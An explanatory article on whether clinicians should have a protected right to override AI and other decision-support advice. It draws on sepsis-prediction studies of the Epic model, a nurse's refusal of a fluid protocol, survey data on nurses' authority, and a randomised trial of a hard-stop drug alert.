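# Clinicians' right to override AI advice, and root cause analysis of their distrust in clinical AI

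## What it means to override clinical AI, and what it means to distrust it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a warning, score, prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. Older forms mostly catch dangerous prescriptions. Newer products estimate which patients will deteriorate, mark abnormalities on scans and suggest treatments. The doctor or nurse who receives the advice can follow or reject it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls that person "the final filter", but warns that people do not always filter well. Hospitals and legislatures must decide whether clinicians should have a protected right to reject the software's advice. Separately, hospitals can find out what to repair by learning why clinicians reject it.

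### How the advice arrives

The drug alert is the simplest kind of software advice. A doctor orders a medicine, and the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and allergies and shows a warning if it finds a listed conflict. The rule is fixed, and in principle anyone can look it up.

A risk score is harder to inspect. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, its second version was running in 731 hospitals, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A score sets off an alert only if it is above a threshold chosen by each health system, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic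 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

Image-reading software marks a suspected nodule or fracture, or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's queue. With a language model, a physician types in a case and gets back possible diagnoses or a proposed treatment in prose. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as systems that learn from data or recognise patterns, rather than follow explicitly programmed logic. By that definition, ordinary drug alerts are not AI, but clinicians' long experience of overriding them shapes how they treat the tools that came later. One study in the review found that clinicians agreed more often with advice phrased as an instruction than with neutrally stated information.

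US law sorts these products partly by whether the clinician has a real chance to disagree. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, software avoids regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they need not rely primarily on it. Drug-interaction notices can qualify. A separate condition excludes software that analyses medical images, even if it explains its recommendations well. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

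AI advice can reach clinicians as a hospital procedure or a colleague's request. A hospital can tie an alert to a protocol, a standing set of instructions for a given condition, so that the software produces only a number but the nurse receives a list of tasks, such as drawing blood and starting fluids. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes one sepsis system whose evaluators tracked deaths and how often alerts led staff to start the protocol. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) begins with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences. A "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, tells her to check on a patient at risk of falling. If a risk score prompted that message, she never sees it. Clinicians can dismiss a number on a screen fairly easily, but refusing a colleague's request or a written hospital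 procedure is harder, even when the same number prompted it.

### What an override needs

An override is a clinician's decision, good or bad, to reject, change or not act on the software's advice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the reasons for overriding. It cautions managers against relying on a single override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians reject. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports a rate of roughly 90% to 95% for alerts on medication and other electronic orders. Whether such a high rate reflects negligence depends on how many of the alerts deserved a response.

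A working right to override takes ability, authority and protection: the software lets you, the rules let you, and nobody punishes you for it.

- Ability fails at a hard stop, an alert that blocks an order until the doctor gets outside permission, for instance from a pharmacist.
- Authority fails when the "dismiss" button works but hospital policy allows only physicians to take a patient off the protocol, and the person at the screen is a nurse.
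- Protection fails when the nurse may dismiss the alert, does so, and receives a disciplinary letter.

Most alerts are softer than the first example. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the message before continuing.

Lawmakers can leave clinical decisions to clinicians without protecting those who override AI. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) recounts how the state kept professional judgment with the clinician in 2026, while its governor vetoed a bill on protecting clinicians who override decision support. This gap also makes hospital data hard to interpret, because staff who fear punishment will rarely override, and their fear can't be distinguished from agreement in the log.

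### How often an alert is right

Two measures describe an alert's record, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The patients in this table are invented:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
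| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The software flags 24 of the 40 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 60%. But it raises 120 alerts to find those 24, so its positive predictive value is 20%. The other 96 alerts are false, so a clinician could, in principle, reject four in five alerts without rejecting a correct one.

Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and set a threshold for each system that gave 60% sensitivity. Positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. The threshold was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so the same score means different things in different hospitals.

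The number of false alerts for each true one also depends on how often predictions are assessed. Using data from a Boston-area hospital network, Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one, when they took one score per hospital stay. When they assessed predictions repeatedly through the stay, which is closer to what clinicians experience, the value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

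Positive predictive value is low partly because sepsis is uncommon. If the invented software worked equally well in a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would raise 120 true alerts and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 60%. In practice, software may not work equally well on sicker patients. Among patients over 69 in the Boston data, sepsis was twice as common as in the whole sample, but positive predictive value was slightly lower because the model flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis.

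### Trust, reliance and warranted distrust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone or something else will further their aims when the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or acting on its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Operators may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise the second possibility in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, where they argue that trust scores cannot be used to tell whether people rely on AI appropriately.

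Much of the medical evidence concerns trust as an attitude. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust did so by asking people about it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a small survey of acute-care clinicians from October 2026, found that 75% trusted AI at least somewhat for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. These figures don't show how the same clinicians would respond to a particular alert about a particular patient.

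Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. The FDA guidance also counts errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt came, and adds that urgency makes the bias worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed more prescribing errors than participants who had no software.

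Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for example, dermatologists mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI's advice was correct. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* distinguishes between general scepticism towards AI, the habit of dismissing whatever contradicts one's intuition, and alert fatigue, in which people stop looking at alerts after repeated false alarms. Any of the three can lead a clinician to dismiss advice with the same click.

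Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Matching one's overall rate of acceptance to the software's overall accuracy is not enough. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor rejects ten of its recommendations at random, the doctor will, on average, accept nine wrong answers and reject nine right ones. That makes 18 errors, compared with ten if the doctor had accepted every recommendation. Doctors need to be able to tell right advice from wrong, but there is little research on this skill in experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

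Lee and See use "distrust" for the error of trusting automation less than its capabilities justify. In ordinary speech, people also distrust things that deserve it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By extension, distrust is warranted when it matches a real fault in the tool, its use or the organisation behind it. Such distrust can be general or confined to one case, a distinction that *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) also draws. A nurse may have good grounds to trust a sepsis score on most days but doubt it for a patient whose racing heart plainly comes from pain after surgery.

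### The arithmetic of discretion

Whether overriding helps patients depends on how good the software is as well as on how good the clinicians are. Suppose the advice answers a yes-or-no question, and let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong. Clinicians override a share *s* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. If nobody overrode anything, the error rate would be *e*. With overrides, the errors are the wrong advice that clinicians let through plus the right advice that they threw out:

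errors = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Overriding therefore reduces errors when *e·s* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*, that is, when more than half of all overrides are correct.

Suppose clinicians reject 60% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations they catch 60 of the 100 wrong ones and introduce 45 errors by rejecting right ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If the software is wrong only 3% of the time, the same clinicians catch 18 errors and introduce about 48.5, so the error rate rises from 3% to 6.05%. Overrides reduce errors only if the software's error rate is above *f*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of wrong advice clinicians reject and *f* is the share of right advice they reject. Here that threshold is about 7.7%. Better software can therefore make overrides harmful even if clinicians' judgment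 gets no worse, unless they override more sparingly as the software improves.

This helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from other research that people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. The clinicians in the example fit both findings, since they override wrong advice at twelve times the rate of right advice, yet most of their overrides of the better software are mistakes. At an error rate of 3%, the ratio would have to exceed 32 to 1 for most overrides to be correct.

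The formula makes three assumptions that don't always hold in medicine. It assumes there are only two possible answers, but a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may pick another wrong dose. It assumes that every override switches to the other answer, but many overrides amount to waiting an hour and repeating the test. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If following wrong advice did three times the harm of rejecting right advice, overriding would be slightly better on balance even at the 3% error rate.

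The value of *e* also depends on which advice is counted. In the sepsis table, 80% of the alerts are wrong, but fewer than 2% of the unflagged patients have sepsis. The same clinicians would cut errors among flagged patients from 80% to 33% but raise them among unflagged patients from 1.8% to 5.6%, mostly by treating people who did not have sepsis. Whether that increase is worth accepting depends on how many needless treatments one would accept to catch a missed case, which the formula leaves out.

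The formula also cannot explain why *s* and *f* have the values they do. Root cause analysis, which hospitals borrowed from the study of industrial accidents, is a structured way to trace an unwanted event to the conditions that produced it and propose changes to them. AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) stresses that the investigation should look past individual mistakes to underlying problems. An investigator of distrust treats the rejected advice as the event and looks for what led staff to reject it, which may be a fault in the software, a badly planned rollout or the clinicians' own bias.

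## A nurse refuses a sepsis protocol in Nevada

In February 2026, Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* told the story of Adam Hart, who has worked as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. A few years earlier, Hart was helping out in the emergency department, listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, followed the hospital's protocol and told him to get the woman into a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

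When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so her body could not easily get rid of a large volume of fluid, and Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

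This account comes mainly from Hart. The article doesn't include the charge nurse's or the physician's version of events, and an earlier report differs on what the physician did. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), written with the Associated Press, the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, with no mention of dopamine. The physician could have ordered both. But if the woman did receive fluids, the dispute was partly about how fast to give them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists the case, but its entry is based on a single report and so adds no confirmation.

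Neither article reports whether the woman had sepsis, but she may well have, since a dialysis catheter gives bacteria a path into the blood. Hart objected to the treatment, not the prediction, so the alert may have been right even if the instruction was wrong.

### How the prediction became an order

The software flagged a patient for possible sepsis. The hospital's protocol specified a treatment for that flag, and the charge nurse told Hart to carry it out. By then, a possible diagnosis had become an order to give her fluids immediately. As far as Hart's account shows, nobody before him had checked whether she could tolerate them.

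The protocol matters as much as the software in this case. In an account from the University of California, a nurse recalls when emergency staff had to put every patient through a laborious sepsis protocol of repeated fluids and checks, whether they needed it or not. That nurse credits an AI model with screening out patients who aren't seriously at risk. A woman with dangerously low blood pressure would probably have set off an older checklist too, and Hart could have had the same argument in a hospital without AI.

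The charge nurse also had reasons to insist. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

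A working override needs ability, authority and protection. Hart clearly had the ability to refuse, because the software could not start the fluids itself. He did not have the authority to take the woman off the protocol. The charge nurse had overruled him, and a physician had to order something else. It is unclear whether he had protection, because the physician ended the dispute before the hospital had to decide whether his refusal was misconduct. The spokesperson's statement puts the care team's judgment above the AI, but this doesn't settle the question, because the charge nurse who insisted on following the alert was also on the care team.

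### What clinicians see and the record lacks

What Hart saw illustrates one argument for a right to override, which is that clinicians notice things nobody has entered in the medical record. Software of this kind works mostly from that record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data the clinician has, such as how patients walk and answer questions. Michelle Collins, a nursing dean, mentioned facial expressions and odours to Euronews.

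The argument for allowing overrides holds even if the software is a better judge than clinicians on average, as long as clinicians sometimes know a decisive fact that the software lacks. Even a very accurate tool will then give some advice that the person at the bedside can recognise as wrong, and a hospital that forbids overrides wastes that knowledge.

But the clinician lacks information too. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a typical case. Over six hours a patient's heart rate rises from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. The patient has vomited once, has a borderline fever and forgot to mention an old wound infection. This might not worry a busy nurse, but a model can combine all of it. A nurse who is sure the patient looks fine cannot tell from the bedside what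 she has missed.

So the argument is strongest when the clinician can name the missing fact, as Hart could. It is weaker for hunches, although nurses have good reason to value them. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that she often senses something wrong from the way a patient's skin looks or feels. But a hunch like hers adds a warning where the software gave none, so she can usually act on it without overriding anything. It is riskier to act on a hunch that a patient the software has flagged is fine.

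Hospitals can also record kidney failure, so a protocol could include an exception for dialysis patients. This would protect all of them, not just the one Hart protected by refusing. Some overrides are therefore a stopgap for a bad protocol. Hospitals would still need overrides, because somebody has to notice that an exception is needed before the hospital can add it, and staff may know very little about a patient who has just arrived by ambulance.

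### Who answers for the decision

The other main argument is about accountability, and it would hold even if clinicians and software were equally accurate. A nurse who gives a harmful treatment may have to answer to the employer, the licensing board and the patient's family, so he needs the power to prevent the harm. Otherwise the hospital holds him responsible for somebody else's decision. That is unfair to him and useless as a safeguard, because the person with the strongest reason to be careful can't act on his doubts. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for a tool's errors.

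A hospital could instead accept responsibility for whatever happens when staff follow its alerts, so that the nurse would no longer answer for a decision he didn't control. Few nurses would be satisfied, since they would still have to do things they believed would hurt a patient. But that is an objection of conscience, and it would apply equally to a bad order from a person.

It is harder to decide how far to protect clinicians from punishment when they override an alert. If clinicians should have authority because they answer for the outcome, they should also answer when they reject a correct alert and the patient dies. A right to override without any consequences would undermine the reason for granting it. One option is to hold clinicians accountable without always punishing them. A hospital could ask for a reason, review what happened to the patient, and discipline only recklessness or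 bad faith.

Accountability in a hospital is also shared. Hart's responsibility for his own actions justified his refusal to give the fluids, but it didn't entitle him to choose dopamine, which was the physician's decision. For nurses, the argument supports a right to decline and to get a quick answer from someone with the authority to change the treatment. Hart got a quick answer because a physician happened to be within earshot. If no physician had been nearby, a patient who did have sepsis might have waited for treatment while the nurses argued.

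### The Epic Sepsis Model

Neither account names the software that raised the sepsis flag at Hart's hospital. The best-studied such product is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Dutta and colleagues call perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a vital sign or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce a risk score. The weights were the same in every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, tested it on 38,455 past hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen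 patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The study found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said nurses and attending physicians would use a higher threshold and see fewer false alarms. It added that, even on the study's own numbers, the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

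The point about thresholds is partly fair, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases the model already missed. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Finding the 183 patients is a real benefit, but staff would have had to assess nearly 7,000 flagged hospitalisations to do so, or about 38 for each patient. Epic's better defence is a comparison with SIRS, a common checklist for sepsis. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company says that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS and caught more of the true cases.

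Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced much of the disagreement to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients that supported this explanation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when they used only earlier data. Some of the model's apparent foresight came from tests and treatments that clinicians had ordered because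 they already suspected sepsis.

The first version was particularly weak in some settings. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases. Its median lead time was zero minutes, so a typical correct alert came no earlier than the sepsis itself. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more cancer patients. That fits the account Beebe, who works in oncology, gave in *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in a nurses' union magazine. She said everybody on her unit knew the sepsis warnings were unhelpful, and she had sent patients to intensive care without the alert ever going off.

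Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis in place of its old one. Independent teams published several evaluations in 2026:

| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
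|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan validation, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, same systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second performed better at every hospital system and every threshold. It also seems to give clinicians new information. When it was right, its score typically crossed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is.

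However, the overall figures somewhat overstate how well Epic's model performs. In the data from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital network, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and a model can score well by separating them from people who are obviously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It was 0.74 for the most urgent emergency cases, which might include a woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window. Hart's patient had just arrived, so Epic's model might have had no usable score for her.

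Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues recommend the usual remedy, which is to silence repeat alerts for a patient. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, because an early false alarm could hide a later, correct warning. They used a version that Epic had not tuned to their hospitals, so a tuned one might do better. Still, a hospital that lets clinicians dismiss an alert has to decide how long the dismissal should last, because a nurse who rightly rejects a warning at noon may need to see the next one at four.

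This evidence does not show whether the second version saves lives, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure that. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. A nurse's distrust of the Epic sepsis alert may therefore be justified at one hospital and out of date at another, even though the alert may look much the same at both.

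### How often nurses can override

The most widely repeated figures on nurses' authority come from National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. It surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. In facilities that use software to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. In facilities where devices capture images and sound to produce pain scores or wound assessments, 29% said they could not change the results.

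These numbers may not represent nurses in general. The union's announcement gives no sampling method or response rate, and Hwang describes the respondents as union members. Mills Rodrigo, in *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*, calls the union more critical of AI than other US unions. Nurses who had bad experiences with AI may also have been more likely to respond.

The wording is a bigger problem. A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to ignore it, just as a doctor can ignore a laboratory result but not edit it. Yet Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) described the 40% as nurses who "aren't able to override predictions", and a commentary in American Nurse claimed that most nurses can't override the algorithm. Neither figure is a majority, and each covers only nurses whose facilities use the relevant kind of software.

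More direct evidence comes from individual hospitals. Healthcare Brew cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question the Epic sepsis model's results without a doctor's approval. Senator Ed Markey, who has proposed a federal right to override, told a Senate hearing about nurses who need permission from a supervisor "three floors away", according to MeriTalk. In both examples, the doctor or supervisor has authority the nurse lacks, although the nurse is usually at the bedside. The union did not survey physicians, so its figures don't measure the gap between the professions.

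Some nurses can reject an alert's conclusion but still have to do the work it creates. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. He told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts, calling the attending physician and writing a report. Kaiser told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams, which can be true even if Mitchell's account is accurate.

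Wells and Park's November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. They used focus groups with nurses, along with news and industry sources, to list the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day. The report includes a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system. Her difficulty resembles Hart's, although scheduling is not clinical advice. When they discuss who is responsible for errors, Wells and Park cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article, so their report doesn't independently confirm either.

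Nurses who lack authority are not necessarily hostile to the technology. In McKinsey's survey *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, 64% of nurses said they would like more AI tools in their work.

At least one group of nurses has won the final say through bargaining. Keck Medicine of USC, a hospital system in Los Angeles, announced it would adopt Clairvia, software that rates how much care each patient needs and so helps determine staffing. The nurses demanded a written commitment that bedside nurses would keep deciding these ratings, and prepared to picket. Management then stated in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the nursing hours a patient needs. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, told Hwang that the nurses would now have to enforce the memo themselves by citing it whenever they disagreed with the software.

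## A randomised trial that nearly removed the override

Hart could refuse to give the fluids because the sepsis software had no control over them. A hard stop can prevent a treatment from going ahead. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, led by the epidemiologist Brian Strom, began a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. They published the results in 2010. The software applied a fixed rule about two drugs and did not use machine learning, but the trial directly tested what happens when clinicians lose most of their ability to override.

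### Why the two drugs are dangerous together

People take warfarin to prevent blood clots, but too strong an effect causes bleeding. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim) can strengthen the effect in several ways, according to Malone, Horn and colleagues in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*. It slows a liver enzyme's breakdown of warfarin, displaces warfarin from the proteins that carry it in the blood, and disturbs the bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. In an example from Patient Care Online, a patient on warfarin gets the antibiotic for a skin infection at a pharmacy they don't normally use, and is hospitalised with a bleed several days later.

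Some patients still need both drugs. Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems, can be fatal. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the recommended treatment, according to Creemers-Schild, Kroon and colleagues (2015) in *Treatment of Pneumocystis pneumonia*, and doctors also use it to prevent the infection. If a patient already takes warfarin, the doctor can test their blood more often and adjust the warfarin dose. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that about 300 of its patients a year received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Ordering both drugs can therefore be the correct decision even when an alert accurately identifies the interaction.

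### How the block worked

HealthExec's *AIM Feature* gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers gave each of 1,981 clinicians a random number, ranked them by it, and assigned the first half to the new alert. Nearly all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. If a clinician in this group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, a pop-up window displayed a message that the system could not process the order. To proceed, the clinician had to either enter prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the order or phone the pharmacist. A doctor treating an active case therefore had to phone.

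Clinicians in the comparison group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist warning them about the combination. The trial therefore compared this warning call with a block that doctors had to phone to remove.

The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. The desired response followed 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. In both groups, most of the clinicians who continued despite the alert were ordering warfarin.

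The ten-minute limit probably makes the block look more effective than it was. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and persuaded the doctor to change it, the change came too late to count, and if a blocked doctor reached the pharmacist after 15 minutes and got the drug, the alert still counted as a success. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts a repeat of the same prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again. The fourfold difference in Pennsylvania shows how well the block stopped orders at the time, but it doesn't show how many patients ended up on both drugs.

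### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would obviously work and that withholding it from the comparison group would therefore be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers monitored patients and stopped early if any were being harmed. The monitoring showed that treatment had been delayed for four patients in the blocked group, two of whom had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

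The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought clinicians had probably been distracted partway through prescribing and never phoned the pharmacist. The trial ended in February 2007, about a month early, and the hospitals abandoned the alert.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed anyone. Penn Medicine said none of the four patients were harmed. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. AI Analytics' copy of the trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on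 Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) classes the consequences as not detrimental. None of these accounts describes a specific injury, and they are compatible if the patients went without drugs they urgently needed but suffered no known injury.

In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the patients who waited for the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the drug interaction. Yet the trial's main measure would have counted such a delay as a success, because the clinician had not reordered the drug within ten minutes.

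Four cases are too few to establish how often a block like this delays necessary treatment. They amount to about 2% of the 194 blocked orders, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 5%. Even if the comparison group had no delays, chance alone would put all four in the blocked group about one time in ten. The way the delays happened is better evidence that the block caused them, because clinicians tried to order a drug and the software stopped them.

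The four cases also don't show that the block did more harm than good. The main result counts orders rather than bleeds, so it can't show how many bleeds the block prevented. An easier way to override the block might have avoided some of the delays, as Strom suggested.

Still, this was a favourable case for a hard stop. The alert covered a single pair of drugs, and Strom considered their interaction one of the very few that matter clinically. A similar block based on a sepsis score, where most alerts are false, would interfere with many more correct decisions.

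### When overriding is easy

Most medication alerts are soft stops. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide even for a single type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
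|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Pharmacists or physicians usually judged an override by comparing the clinician's stated reason with the patient's chart and with criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier research. Pairs of judges agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But this shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way. The criteria differed between studies and could be lenient. "Will monitor" often counted as a good reason, although nobody had confirmed that the physicians did monitor their patients.

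Much of the spread comes from comparing different things. The 29.4% figure is from a study of kidney alerts, while the 100% is for allergy alerts in outpatients. The setting matters too. In two studies with the same lead author, reviewers approved 12% of interaction alert overrides among outpatients and 62% among inpatients. The 0% figure for interaction alerts comes from an intensive care study of overrides that clinicians justified by calling the warning inaccurate. In another intensive care study from about the same time, which wasn't limited to overrides made for that reason, the figure was 82%.

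In one intensive care study, overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate were also more dangerous, with 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate overrides. The overrides were not assigned at random, so sicker patients could account for some of the gap, but the gap suggests that the reviewers were detecting real mistakes.

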